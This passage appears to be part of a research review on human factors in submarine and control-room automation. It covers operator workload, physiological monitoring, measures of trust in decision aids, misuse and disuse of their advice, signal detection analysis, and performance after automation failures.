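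Southampton's studies compare individual roles using records of communications and tasks. *Land Ahoy!*, by Roberts, Stanton and Fay, compared easier inshore missions, with five vessels nearby, with harder ones, with eight. The operations officer, who combined sonar and periscope information, faced significantly more demand than any other operator, and about as much in the easier missions as in the harder ones. The team as a whole tended to communicate more in the harder missions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). On missions to return to periscope depth, the sonar controller and the operations officer were the busiest.

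In their 2019 overview, Roberts and colleagues describe the operations officer as often extremely overloaded. A speed estimate could take more than 15 minutes to get from a sonar operator into a motion analyst's solution. The officer of the watch frequently had to ask for information that nobody had volunteered. Meanwhile, the second sonar operator and the second motion analyst had spare capacity.

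These findings show where demand was heaviest, which is useful for deciding where a decision aid might help. An experienced operations officer might handle a stream of messages calmly, so the findings are not evidence of who was most stressed.

### The dispute over physiological monitoring

Teams in a control room talk constantly, which makes their heart signals harder to interpret. *Speech Detection via Respiratory Inductance Plethysmography, Thoracic Impedance, Accelerometers, and Gyroscopes* (Saygin, Schoenmakers and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that speech raises heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance. For some cardiovascular measures, the effect can match or exceed that of a stressful mental task. Speakers also take short breaths in and long breaths out, which can increase heart-rate variability and hide the fall that stress would normally cause. In one experiment the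 paper describes, heart-rate variability fell when people did mental arithmetic silently but not when they did it aloud. The operations officer's heart might therefore beat faster than a sonar operator's simply because the officer talks more.

Posture and movement cause similar problems. Dias and colleagues monitored 72 US Air Force clinicians who cared for simulated casualties in a mock aircraft. From rest to simulation, median RMSSD fell from 34.4 to 20.7 milliseconds and median heart rate rose from 80.9 to 104.3 beats per minute. But the clinicians had rested sitting down and did most of the work standing up, so the researchers compared 28 people at rest and during a simulated take-off, when they were also seated. RMSSD was still 22.9 milliseconds lower during take-off, and heart rate was 20.2 beats per minute higher. Posture could not explain these changes, but the clinicians were also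 talking while they planned, which could account for some of the rise in heart rate. Speech is less likely to explain the fall in RMSSD, since it tends to raise variability.

Individual differences are another obstacle. During the simulations, the clinicians' heart measures were almost unrelated to their NASA-TLX scores. After the researchers accounted for each person's resting RMSSD, a lower RMSSD during the work was associated with higher ratings of mental demand and time pressure. Heart rate still showed no clear relationship with the ratings and was more closely related to how much people moved.

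Fixed heart rate thresholds can contradict each other, which is a reason to distrust them. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) describes a scheme that treats 100 to 125 beats per minute, or 40 to 65 above rest, as moderate workload. The clinicians' median of 104 would count as moderate by the first rule, but their rise of about 23 would count as low by the second.

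Physiological monitoring runs continuously and does not interrupt the operator. Dias and colleagues could use 92.6% of their two-minute heart recordings, and the clinicians found the chest strap comfortable. In *A predictive decision-support framework for monitoring navigator functional states using psychophysiological modeling*, Kucherenko (2026) argues that ships' systems track the vessel and its surroundings but do little to monitor the navigator's state. He proposes software that would predict fatigue and stress, and tested the approach with data from a bridge simulator and from ships at sea. Such a system would appeal to a submarine crew that can't stop to fill in a questionnaire.

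The evidence better supports using physiological signals alongside other measures than relying on them alone. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 3*, Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared workload measures across four nuclear control-room studies. Several measures detected meaningful changes, and some physiological measures agreed with the NASA-TLX, but the researchers urged caution with heart data when operators talk or move.

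Di Pompeo, Tritto and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological activation regimes reveal distinct autonomic mechanisms underlying operational performance*, looked for links between heart-rate variability and performance in 42 people doing a flight simulation. None remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Their experiment also shows how hard it is to vary stress alone. One group did two tasks, and the "stress" group did the same two plus others, such as answering radio calls. The extra tasks may have caused stress, but they also increased workload, so a difference between the groups could come from either.

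A control-room study could reduce these problems by comparing each operator with their own seated baseline, adding a distress questionnaire and recording when they speak. Saygin and colleagues tested several ways to detect speech without a microphone, using laboratory data from 56 people. The best was a motion sensor on the upper breastbone. It scored 99.6% on people whose data had not been used to train the software, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. The sensor detects the voice's vibration but does not record words, so it might be acceptable in a room where conversations are secret.

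## How is trust measured, and how can one tell whether it is justified?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers cannot observe it directly. They ask operators how much they trust a decision aid, or they record whether operators accept its advice, check it or override it. To tell whether the trust is justified, researchers also need to know which advice was right.

### Disposition, situation and experience

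A sonar operator may accept an aid's label of "merchant ship" without checking it because they trust most software (dispositional trust), because the contact is loud and seems easy to classify (situational trust), or because they have watched the aid label merchant ships correctly all week (learned trust). *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) takes this division from a review by Hoff and Bashir.

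When researchers should measure trust depends on which kind they are studying. They can measure people's disposition to trust before they use the aid, but have to repeat the measurement to see what people learn from using it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) note in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a guide to the available methods, that disposition matters less as people gain experience. To isolate the effect of a situation, researchers can compare the same person's trust in the same aid under different conditions.

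Learned trust is hard to study in a laboratory because participants may have only an hour or two with the aid. Balfe and colleagues therefore gave their experienced rail signallers a questionnaire about nine factors, including the software's reliability, its predictability and how well they understood it. They also watched the signallers for 90 minutes and recorded how much time they spent monitoring, intervening or doing something unrelated. Understanding was the strongest factor, whereas laboratory studies had usually pointed to reliability and competence. Railway software has to be highly reliable before anyone installs it, so other factors may matter more. The same could be true of an aid that a navy has approved for a submarine.

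### Questionnaires

Kohn and colleagues found sixteen types of self-report measure of trust. The most popular published questionnaire is a 12-item checklist by Jian and colleagues. Some items concern trust, such as whether the system is reliable, and others concern distrust, such as whether it is deceptive. Researchers often reverse the distrust scores and combine all the scores into one total. Critics have found that answers lean towards trust and that the checklist is less sensitive than some alternatives. Others doubt that trust and distrust are opposites. An operator might expect an aid to be right nearly every time but remain wary of the damage a mistake could do, and a single total would hide this.

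Madsen and Gregor's 25-item questionnaire measures five aspects of trust: how understandable, competent and reliable the system seems, how much faith people have in it, and how attached they are to it. Wenskovitch and colleagues chose a modified version for a simulated power-grid control room, where a neural network recommended ways to keep equipment within its limits. They point out that the questionnaire measures perceived reliability, which may differ from actual reliability.

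Most often, though, researchers write their own questions, and many ask only one, such as how much the participant trusts the system. A single question is quick, but researchers can't easily compare answers to differently worded questions. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking a question from a tested questionnaire instead.

Questionnaires also differ in what they measure. Many combine trust with beliefs about the automation. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) objects that some also include people's intention to use it, although Lee and See treat beliefs, trust and intention as separate steps towards reliance.

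People usually fill in long trust questionnaires after a mission, as they do the NASA-TLX, so their answers depend on memory. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists this reliance on memory among the weaknesses of self-report.

### Rating trust during a mission

The Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) is a single rating of trust from 1 to 5 that people can update while they work. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) introduced it in a simulated search for tornado survivors. The 28 participants supervised four or eight drones for 12 minutes at a time and received suggested flight paths, some of which led through smoke or out of the search area. One key raised the rating by a point, another lowered it and a third confirmed it. A prompt flashed 30 seconds after each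 rating.

Prompting participants for trust ratings disturbed the work less than a questionnaire would have, but participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud. The researchers treated each rating as valid until the next one, so if a busy operator doesn't update a rating of 4 after the aid makes a mistake, the record will show high trust in an aid that the operator may already doubt.

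*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested CONS in an F-16 simulator with 14 military pilots, who averaged about 1,600 flying hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes while supervising four uncrewed aircraft from a tablet in the cockpit. In each mission, they had to decide whether each of five possible air-defence targets was real or a decoy.

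The tablet combined the aircraft's sensor readings into a confidence score for each target. Participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, but could first open and check the separate readings. After each decision, they received a message showing whether they had been right. They could rate their trust at any time, and the rating control blinked after 45 seconds without a rating. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them, which was meant to increase workload.

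Scielzo and Lin's results section gives this schedule for the advice:

| Mission | First three recommendations | Last two recommendations | Hostile boats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | No |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | No |

Average trust was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, which began with good advice, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4, which began with bad advice. The difference was large and statistically significant (p < 0.01). Trust did not differ significantly between missions 2 and 3, even though two of the five recommendations in mission 3 were wrong. Scielzo and Lin conclude that the first few recommendations anchored people's trust for the rest of the mission.

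That conclusion is less certain than the overall difference. The bad advice in mission 3 came last, so many of the ratings may have been made before it, and a mission average could hide a late fall in trust. The paper also describes the schedule inconsistently. Its design table lists all the advice in mission 3 as wrong and the first two recommendations in mission 4 as right, but the trust ratings fit the version in the results section much better.

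CONS ratings correlated moderately with a longer trust questionnaire that participants completed after each mission (r = 0.59). This suggests that the two measure something similar, though they share only about 35% of their variation. The paper reports no significant relationship between CONS ratings and performance in its results, although its discussion links higher ratings to better performance. Questionnaire scores correlated with how accurately people identified targets (r = 0.41) and how often they followed the advice (r = 0.48). These correlations do not show that trust improved performance, because good advice could have raised both trust and accuracy.

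The pilots also scored higher than the novices on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 3.58. Flying experience may not explain this difference, because the pilots were about 17 years older on average and people who distrust technology may be less likely to become pilots.

Researchers would like to estimate trust without asking people to rate it. Scielzo and Lin fitted participants with wrist sensors, but the simulator's metal shell disrupted the wireless signal and they lost much of the data. Pilots' heart rates differed slightly around messages telling them whether they had been right, but success or surprise could have caused the difference. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, worked on a model that estimates trust from where people look. According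 to Scielzo and Lin, it was trained on CONS ratings from the earlier drone experiment. Such a model could estimate trust continuously, but its training data would include any ratings that people had forgotten to update.

### Accepting, checking and overriding advice

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) favours behavioural measures of trust in real work because software can record what operators do without interrupting them. Behavioural measures also show whether operators use the automation's labels, which matters most for safety because a wrong label affects the tactical picture only if somebody uses it.

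Accepting or rejecting advice is an ambiguous sign of trust because workload and self-confidence also affect the decision. Kohn and colleagues add that people may prefer to rely on themselves when the risk is high.

Checking is a similarly ambiguous measure of trust. Hartzler and colleagues treated accepting advice unread as a sign of high trust, checking it as a sign of moderately low trust and rejecting it unread as a sign of very low trust. Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions, rejected 96 sets unread and accepted only 23 unread. By these definitions, most people had little trust in the system, but the researchers thought people checked nearly everything because the workload was low enough to allow it. In a control room, checking a label may mean listening to one contact while several others wait, so an operator with the same level of trust might check much less.

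People more often accepted advice without reading it when they had reported higher trust in the CONS ratings, but the relationship was modest, with an effect size of 0.26. After checking routes, they accepted good ones nearly three times as often as poor ones. Hartzler and colleagues argue that a decision made after checking depends on what the person found, so it is weak evidence of how much they trusted the system beforehand.

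### Why a trust rating cannot show calibration

Suppose an operator rates their trust in a classification aid at 4 out of 5. That might be reasonable if the aid is right 95% of the time, but too high if it is right 60% of the time. Even when researchers know the aid's reliability, they have no rule for converting it into points on the trust scale. In the F-16 experiment, trust fell when the advice got worse, as it should have, but without such a rule nobody can tell whether a rating of 2.37 was low enough.

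A high score is not evidence of overtrust, because a person with calibrated trust should give a high score to a tool that is nearly always right. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a 2020 study of how people use weather-hazard forecasts when choosing a flight path, nevertheless interprets high scores on the 12-item checklist as overtrust and low scores as distrust.

Researchers can learn more about whether trust is justified by comparing trust ratings of aids whose reliability they know. In an experiment described in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), 161 students supervised four drones that identified vehicles as friendly or enemy. For some students all four drones were always right, and for others one drone was right only 70% of the time. In half the conditions, students were told how accurate each drone was and got feedback after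 every response.

Students who received no accuracy figures or feedback trusted the unreliable drone about as much as the three perfect ones. Students who received both gave ratings that better matched the drones' reliability. The comparison reveals poor calibration without requiring a "correct" rating for a 70% reliable drone. However, better-calibrated ratings did not lead to clearly better performance. The experiment also can't show whether the accuracy figures or the feedback improved the ratings, because students received them together.

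In a submarine experiment, researchers could collect separate trust ratings for each of an aid's functions and for different waters, since one overall rating would hide any differences between them.

### Counting misuse and disuse

To judge reliance, researchers need to sort an operator's decisions by whether the advice was right. Imagine that an aid gives 100 recommendations, each a choice between two labels, and that 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Rejecting a wrong label then means choosing the right one. Two operators respond as follows:

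| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 76 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Right advice rejected (disuse) | 4 of 80, or 5% | 24 of 80, or 30% |
| Wrong advice accepted (misuse) | 12 of 20, or 60% | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 74 |

Operator A accepts most of the aid's mistakes but still makes more correct decisions than Operator B, because the aid is right four times as often as it is wrong. Operator B catches nearly all the mistakes but rejects so much good advice that accepting all the aid's advice would have produced more correct decisions (80).

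The overall agreement rate, which is the share of advice an operator accepts, does not show these differences. It is 88% for A and 58% for B. Even an operator whose agreement rate matches the aid's 80% accuracy can make many mistakes. An operator who accepted 80 of 100 recommendations at random would, on average, accept 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. That operator would misuse the aid in 80% of the cases where it was wrong, disuse it in 20% of the cases where it was right, and make only 68 correct decisions. Another operator with the same agreement rate could accept only the 80 right recommendations and make no mistakes.

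Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same criticism of agreement rates in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight of the experiments reported an agreement rate. Thirteen measured over-reliance on wrong advice, but only eight measured under-reliance on right advice. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would rate B far above A and miss B's 24 unnecessary rejections.

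The number of correct decisions is not always the best way to rank operators either, because some mistakes cost more than others. Suppose that rejecting right advice costs 1 unit, perhaps a minute's delay, and accepting wrong advice costs k units. The total costs are:

A: 4 + 12k

B: 24 + 2k

The two are equal when k is 2. If accepting a wrong label is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one, B is the better operator. At k = 5, for example, A's weighted errors total 64 and B's total 34. If a wrong label could lead to a collision and a rejected one only means another minute of listening, B's caution is worthwhile. But if the team has to classify many contacts quickly, the delays could become dangerous and A might be the better choice.

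### Separating judgement from caution

One operator might reject more advice than another because they are better at spotting mistakes or because they are more cautious. Signal detection theory can be used to measure these separately. The theory describes how people decide whether a signal is present when the evidence is uncertain (*Beyond detection rate*, 2025), as a sonar operator does when listening for a faint vessel. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to deciding whether advice is right.

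Imagine that each recommendation seems more or less believable to the operator. Right advice usually seems more believable than wrong advice, but the two overlap. The operator accepts anything above some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the operator tells right advice from wrong. The criterion, c, measures how believable advice must be before the operator accepts it. If H is the acceptance rate for right advice and F is the acceptance rate for wrong advice, then:

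d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for larger proportions and negative for smaller ones. A d′ of 0 means the operator accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The operator tends to accept advice if c is negative and to reject it if c is positive.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
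|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.645 | 0.253 | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Operator B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.524 | −1.282 | 1.81 | 0.38 |

Operator B is better than A at telling good advice from bad, but B's criterion for accepting advice is too strict for an aid that is right 80% of the time. If B kept the same sensitivity and adopted A's criterion, B would accept about 77 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones, for 87 correct decisions compared with A's 84. A's criterion is already close to the best one for A's sensitivity, assuming both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

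The two operators therefore need different help. Learning how reliable the aid is might encourage B to accept more of its advice. Telling A to be more cautious would prevent some misuse but cause more disuse. A needs a better way to recognise wrong advice, such as seeing the evidence behind each label.

The criterion can also describe how an alarm changes people's judgements. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019) compared each participant's criterion for reporting a problem when there was no alarm system with their criterion after a red warning or a green all-clear. The shifts were the measure of reliance, and participants answered separate questions about trust and self-confidence. In sonar, a similar comparison could show whether an operator needs less evidence to report a vessel once the software has flagged one.

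These measures are imprecise when the aid makes few mistakes. B's misuse rate is based on only 20 wrong recommendations. If B had accepted three of them instead of two, d′ would have been about 1.56 instead of 1.81. A more reliable aid would make even fewer mistakes, and if an operator rejected them all, z(F) would be infinite, so researchers would have to adjust the figures before using the formulas. The formulas also assume that the believability of right and wrong advice follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true of real sonar contacts.

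### What would the operator have decided alone?

Even separate misuse and disuse rates do not show how much the advice changed an operator's decisions, because an operator who accepts a correct label may have already reached the same answer. Raees and Papangelis describe a solution, used in 20 of their 22 experiments, in which participants first make their own decision, then see the advice and can change their answer.

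Suppose Operator A's first answer was right in 60 of the 80 cases where the recommendation was right, and A switched to the right answer in 16 of the other 20. Suppose also that A's first answer was right in 12 of the 20 cases where the recommendation was wrong, and A abandoned the right answer in four of those 12. The totals match the earlier table, with 76 right recommendations accepted and 12 wrong ones. But A had already made eight of those 12 mistakes in the first answers, so the advice caused only four. It also corrected 16 mistakes, which raised A's correct decisions from 72 to 84.

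Berger and colleagues calculate H and F only from cases in which the person's first answer disagreed with the AI. This makes A's H 16 out of 20 and F 4 out of 12. A's sensitivity changes little, from 1.39 to about 1.27, but the criterion moves from −0.95 to about −0.21. Much of A's apparent willingness to accept advice came from cases in which A's first answer already matched the AI's. Researchers therefore cannot fairly compare scores from an experiment that counts all advice with scores from one that counts only disagreements.

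Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets from tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos, covering 1,229 people and more than 41,000 decisions. The AI was right 77% of the time overall. When it contradicted people, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages imply that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong (d′ of about 0.43) and too reluctant to change their minds (c of about 0.63). None of the tasks involved submarines, and the results may depend on people having time to form a first opinion.

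Asking people to answer before they see the aid's advice takes time, and thinking the problem through first may change how they use that advice. Raees and Papangelis report that interventions that make people think before accepting advice have often improved their reliance on it. An experiment that requires a first answer may therefore show less misuse than would occur in a control room where the aid's label appears at once.

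Researchers can avoid this by giving the same cases to a separate group that works without the aid. Berger and colleagues did this for four of their datasets, estimating how far advice had moved people's answers away from the unaided group's. In a submarine experiment, the unaided group could classify the same contacts under the same time pressure. The comparison would show how much the aid changed decisions on average, but not which operators it had misled.

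## What happens when automation that usually works fails?

Operators can learn when to doubt a decision aid that makes a mistake every few minutes, but they get no such practice with automation that rarely makes mistakes. It may work well for weeks before its first failure, when the operator has to notice that something is wrong and do the task by hand. Return-to-manual performance is how quickly and accurately people do the task after the automation has failed to do it. Operators may miss a failure because they trust the automation too much, but also because they are overloaded or bored, or have sensibly decided to look elsewhere.

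### Automation that advises and automation that acts

Researchers at UWA have studied these failures in simulated submarine track management. Chen, Visser, Huf and Loft (2017) ran three experiments with automation that gathered and analysed information but made no decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues (2020) compared low and high degrees of automation. *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2022) compared automation that recommends an action with automation that carries it out.

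Participants classified and marked contacts as usual, but also had to dive when necessary. One group worked without automation, a second received recommendations from it, and a third had automation that took the actions itself. Late in the task, the automation recommended a wrong classification to the second group and entered it for the third.

Before the failure, both kinds of automation had lowered workload. People who received recommendations did better on the automated task than people without automation, but worse on the task they still had to do alone. The automation that did the task itself scored perfectly on it, which was guaranteed until it failed. It did not measurably harm performance on the remaining task, situation awareness or return-to-manual performance.

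When the automation failed, people whose automation acted for them were less likely to notice than people who received recommendations. Immediately after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked by hand throughout.

These participants showed no return-to-manual deficit, but they did worse just after the failure. A likely explanation is that they could still classify contacts but did not know that they needed to. Tatasciore and colleagues warn designers that performance may suffer until the operator detects the failure. In a control room, the wrong label would distort the contact's estimated range during that time.

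The two versions also differed in how visible the mistake was. Operators who have to accept or reject each recommendation see the wrong one at least briefly, while those whose automation enters the classification have to look for the error. The two groups could therefore differ in how often they detect it even if they trust the automation equally. Having to read each recommendation probably also takes attention away from other work.

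### The lumberjack effect

Griffiths and colleagues describe a general prediction from a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that, as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and workload falls, but situation awareness and performance after a return to manual control get worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team used rankings. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and gave two conditions the same rank if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. If there are no ties:

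tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares no automation, a low degree of automation and a high degree, and people perform best with the low degree and worst with none. Two of the three pairs are in the predicted order and one is reversed, so tau is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. Tau ranges from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a complete reversal.

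| Outcome as the degree of automation rises | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | 0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance on that task | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The evidence that automation improves routine performance is much stronger than the evidence that it reduces situation awareness or worsens return-to-manual performance. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. Return-to-manual performance got worse in five of nine experiments. The team also used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. The results for return-to-manual performance (p = 0.031) and situation awareness (p = 0.049) were significant, but neither would have been in a two-tailed test at the usual threshold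 of 0.05.

Onnasch and colleagues also counted some missed automation failures as evidence of lost situation awareness. That makes it harder to use their results to show that lost awareness causes people to miss failures.

The team's most specific claim is that the drawbacks of automation increase sharply once it goes beyond analysing information and starts to select actions. They suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay better informed about the situation. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, average tau was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance. Only two of the six experiments contributed to the second figure, and members of the meta-analysis team had worked on both.

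The submarine experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues partly fits this prediction. Automation helped with the routine task and reduced workload, and the higher degree of automation made people less likely to notice the failure. The lumberjack effect also predicts that the higher degree will reduce situation awareness and return-to-manual performance, but it did not measurably reduce either compared with no automation. Only the lower degree, which just gave recommendations, harmed performance on the remaining task.

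Those null results suggest that an operator can have good general awareness of the contacts and still miss a wrong entry for one of them, although they don't prove that automation did no harm to awareness or manual skill. A navy that tested only those two things could approve automation whose errors operators tend to overlook.

### Slower recovery in air traffic control

Griffiths and colleagues found a different pattern in their air traffic control experiment. The higher-degree automation moved aircraft itself, while the lower-degree version only highlighted conflicts. When the automation missed a conflict, students with the higher-degree version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than students with the lower-degree version. The proportion of missed conflicts that students resolved did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.14).

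One aircraft in the simulation's display flies at 510 knots, so it would travel about 1.7 nautical miles during the 12.1-second delay, about a third of the 5-mile separation that the students had to maintain. A ship at 12 knots would travel only about 80 yards in that time. A submarine crew could usually tolerate such a delay, but they might also take much longer to notice the problem because a contact's position changes so slowly.

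The response times cover only the conflicts that students resolved, so they exclude students who never reacted. They may also reflect how willing students were to intervene. Students with the lower degree of automation raised more false alarms about aircraft that would pass close to each other but stay far enough apart. The automation highlighted those pairs along with the real conflicts, which could have made students readier to act in general. Some of their speed could therefore have come from a looser criterion, in signal detection terms, rather than better judgement.

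The lower-degree version, by contrast, required students to keep judging whether aircraft would conflict, so they stayed in practice at the task they had to do when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues expected this kind of benefit from leaving people to choose their own actions. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so they could not test whether it explained the faster recovery. They expected the higher degree of automation to lower workload, but found only a non-significant trend (p = 0.08).

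The students also had far more warning than someone facing a first failure. The automation missed two conflicts in each of three half-hour scenarios, or one about every 15 minutes. In the submarine experiment, the automation worked until it failed late in the task.

### The dispute over real workplaces

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to complex work, where an earlier paper of theirs reported no such trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this evidence did not properly test the prediction. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered five criticisms and remained sceptical.

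In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether the existing data can support design decisions in complex workplaces. They ask why guidance for designers still depends on a model whose predictions they consider doubtful.

Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign in their meta-analysis that experience changed the trade-off, but only three of the 18 experiments tested experts, which could easily be too few to reveal a difference. Students took part in 14 of the others, and Air Force personnel who were new to the task took part in another. The submarine result is useful here because the task resembles part of a real job, though participants worked alone.

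Some of the disagreement may come from the word "failure". Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* that researchers have not explained the term well enough to know which failures can test a prediction. They discuss three aviation safety events that do not fit a narrow definition. Chiou (2024) compares this to researchers' struggle to define trust in automation in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, and favours allowing several definitions. In a control room, at least four different events could count as a failure.

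| What happens | Example | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The automation stops working | The classifier shuts down | Take over the task |
| The automation misses something | It fails to flag a contact that is closing | Notice the contact without help |
| The automation gives a wrong answer | It labels a trawler "merchant ship" | Doubt a plausible label and correct it |
| The automation works as designed in the wrong conditions | It uses deep-water assumptions near a coast | Recognise that the assumptions no longer hold |

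Onnasch and colleagues examined return-to-manual performance after complete breakdowns, when people had to resume the whole task. Griffiths and colleagues tested automation that missed some conflicts but still handled others. In the submarine simulations, the automation gave participants a wrong classification. People might recover well from a breakdown they can see and still overlook a wrong label, so these experiments can give different results without contradicting one another.

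### Is a missed failure complacency?

Accident investigators and researchers often describe an operator who misses a failure as complacent. According to the *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023), researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of complacency, but a workable one is that a person monitoring automation checks it less often than they should, and the system performs worse as a result. To call an operator complacent, researchers therefore need to know how often the operator should have checked, as well as that they missed a failure.

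That depends on the cost of checking. Let p be the chance that a label is wrong, L the cost of leaving a wrong label in place, and c the cost of a check. If a check always reveals the mistake, it is worthwhile when:

p × L > c

Suppose checking a label takes one minute, and a wrong label for a distant merchant ship does as much harm as losing 30 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30, or about 3.3%.

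The operator doesn't know the true chance of a mistake and has to estimate it from experience. One simple method, Laplace's rule of succession, treats all error rates as equally likely at first. After n correct labels and no wrong ones, the estimated chance that the next label is wrong is 1 / (n + 2). After 10 correct labels the estimate is 8.3%, so the operator should still check. After 50 it is 1.9%, and checking this merchant ship is no longer worth the time. If label 51 is wrong, the operator will miss the error even though every choice was reasonable.

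If wrongly labelling a warship close to the submarine would do as much harm as losing 300 minutes, a one-minute check is worthwhile as long as the chance of a wrong label is at least 1 in 300. An operator who has seen 50 correct labels should still check the warship. Someone who stops checking both vessels is complacent about the warship, but may be using their time well by not checking the merchant ship.

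This reasoning helps explain what *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls the automation conundrum, which is that people become less likely to notice problems and intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable. Some of that decline would occur even if every operator responded sensibly to the evidence. Safety can also improve despite the decline. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 contacts and is right 90% of the time. If the operator catches 80% of its mistakes, 20 wrong labels remain. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, only eight remain even if the operator catches just 20% of the mistakes. The more reliable aid would still be worse overall if its few mistakes involved the most dangerous contacts.

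### Overload, boredom and lost awareness

An operator may intend to check a label but never get to it. Automation frees attention for other tasks, and a busy operator will use it for them. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* examined a related problem in simulated driving, where the automation stopped steering properly without warning. The researchers varied how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing and also tested drivers under extra mental load, and both affected how drivers responded. A driver who reacts late under that load may have had less attention to spare, whatever they thought of the automation.

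Having too little to do can have the same result. The *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* notes that passively monitoring automation can contribute to boredom. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* compares findings that people react more slowly and less accurately when they no longer control a system themselves with findings that readers understand less of a text when their minds wander. The similarity makes mind wandering a plausible reason for missing a failure, but it doesn't show that mind wandering causes the slow reactions. An operator could stare at an automatic classification for several minutes while thinking about something else.

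Operators can also miss an automation failure because they have lost situation awareness. For example, the automation might label a contact "merchant ship" just after it has made three sharp turns. An operator who remembers the turns might question the label, since merchant ships normally hold a steady course, but one who has lost track of them has no reason to object, even if they look directly at the label and generally distrust the software.

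Some of the automation's mistakes are also too hard to spot, however carefully an operator checks. It would be unfair to blame trust for a missed mistake unless people working without automation could usually classify the same contact correctly.

### The evidence that trust causes misses

In the air traffic control study, students with the higher-degree automation trusted it almost one standard deviation more and responded more slowly when it failed. This is consistent with the idea that trust slows responses, but the automation also did more of their work, so the higher trust may not have caused the delay.

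Griffiths and colleagues asked each student about trust 30 times, so they could compare times when the same student trusted the automation more or less. When a student's trust was one point above their own average on a 10-point scale, the student was 1.36 times more likely to resolve a conflict that the automation had missed. If trust generally made people stop checking, students should have been less likely to resolve these conflicts when their trust was higher. The researchers suggest that rising trust may have reflected a better ability to predict what the automation would do.

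In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, by contrast, students using higher-degree automation responded more slowly after their trust rose, especially if they already trusted the automation more than others did. The newer experiment tested another 102 students with the same kind of automation and did not reproduce that result. Among these students, trust predicted neither how often they resolved the missed conflicts nor how quickly. The positive relationship appeared in the lower-degree group and when the researchers combined the two groups.

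These findings are correlations, so they don't rule out excessive trust as a cause of some misses, but they make it unsafe to infer excessive trust from a miss. A student who understands the automation well may give it a high trust rating and also know what to watch for.

### How to tell the causes apart

To identify the cause of a miss, researchers need to know what the operator was doing before the failure. Eye tracking and a log of which contacts the operator opened would show whether they checked the label. Asking the operator about the contact involved would show what they knew about it. Researchers could then change one condition at a time and see whether detection improved.

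| Possible cause | What to look for before the failure | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive trust | Belief that the aid is more reliable than it is, and few checks even of dangerous contacts | Tell participants how reliable it is |
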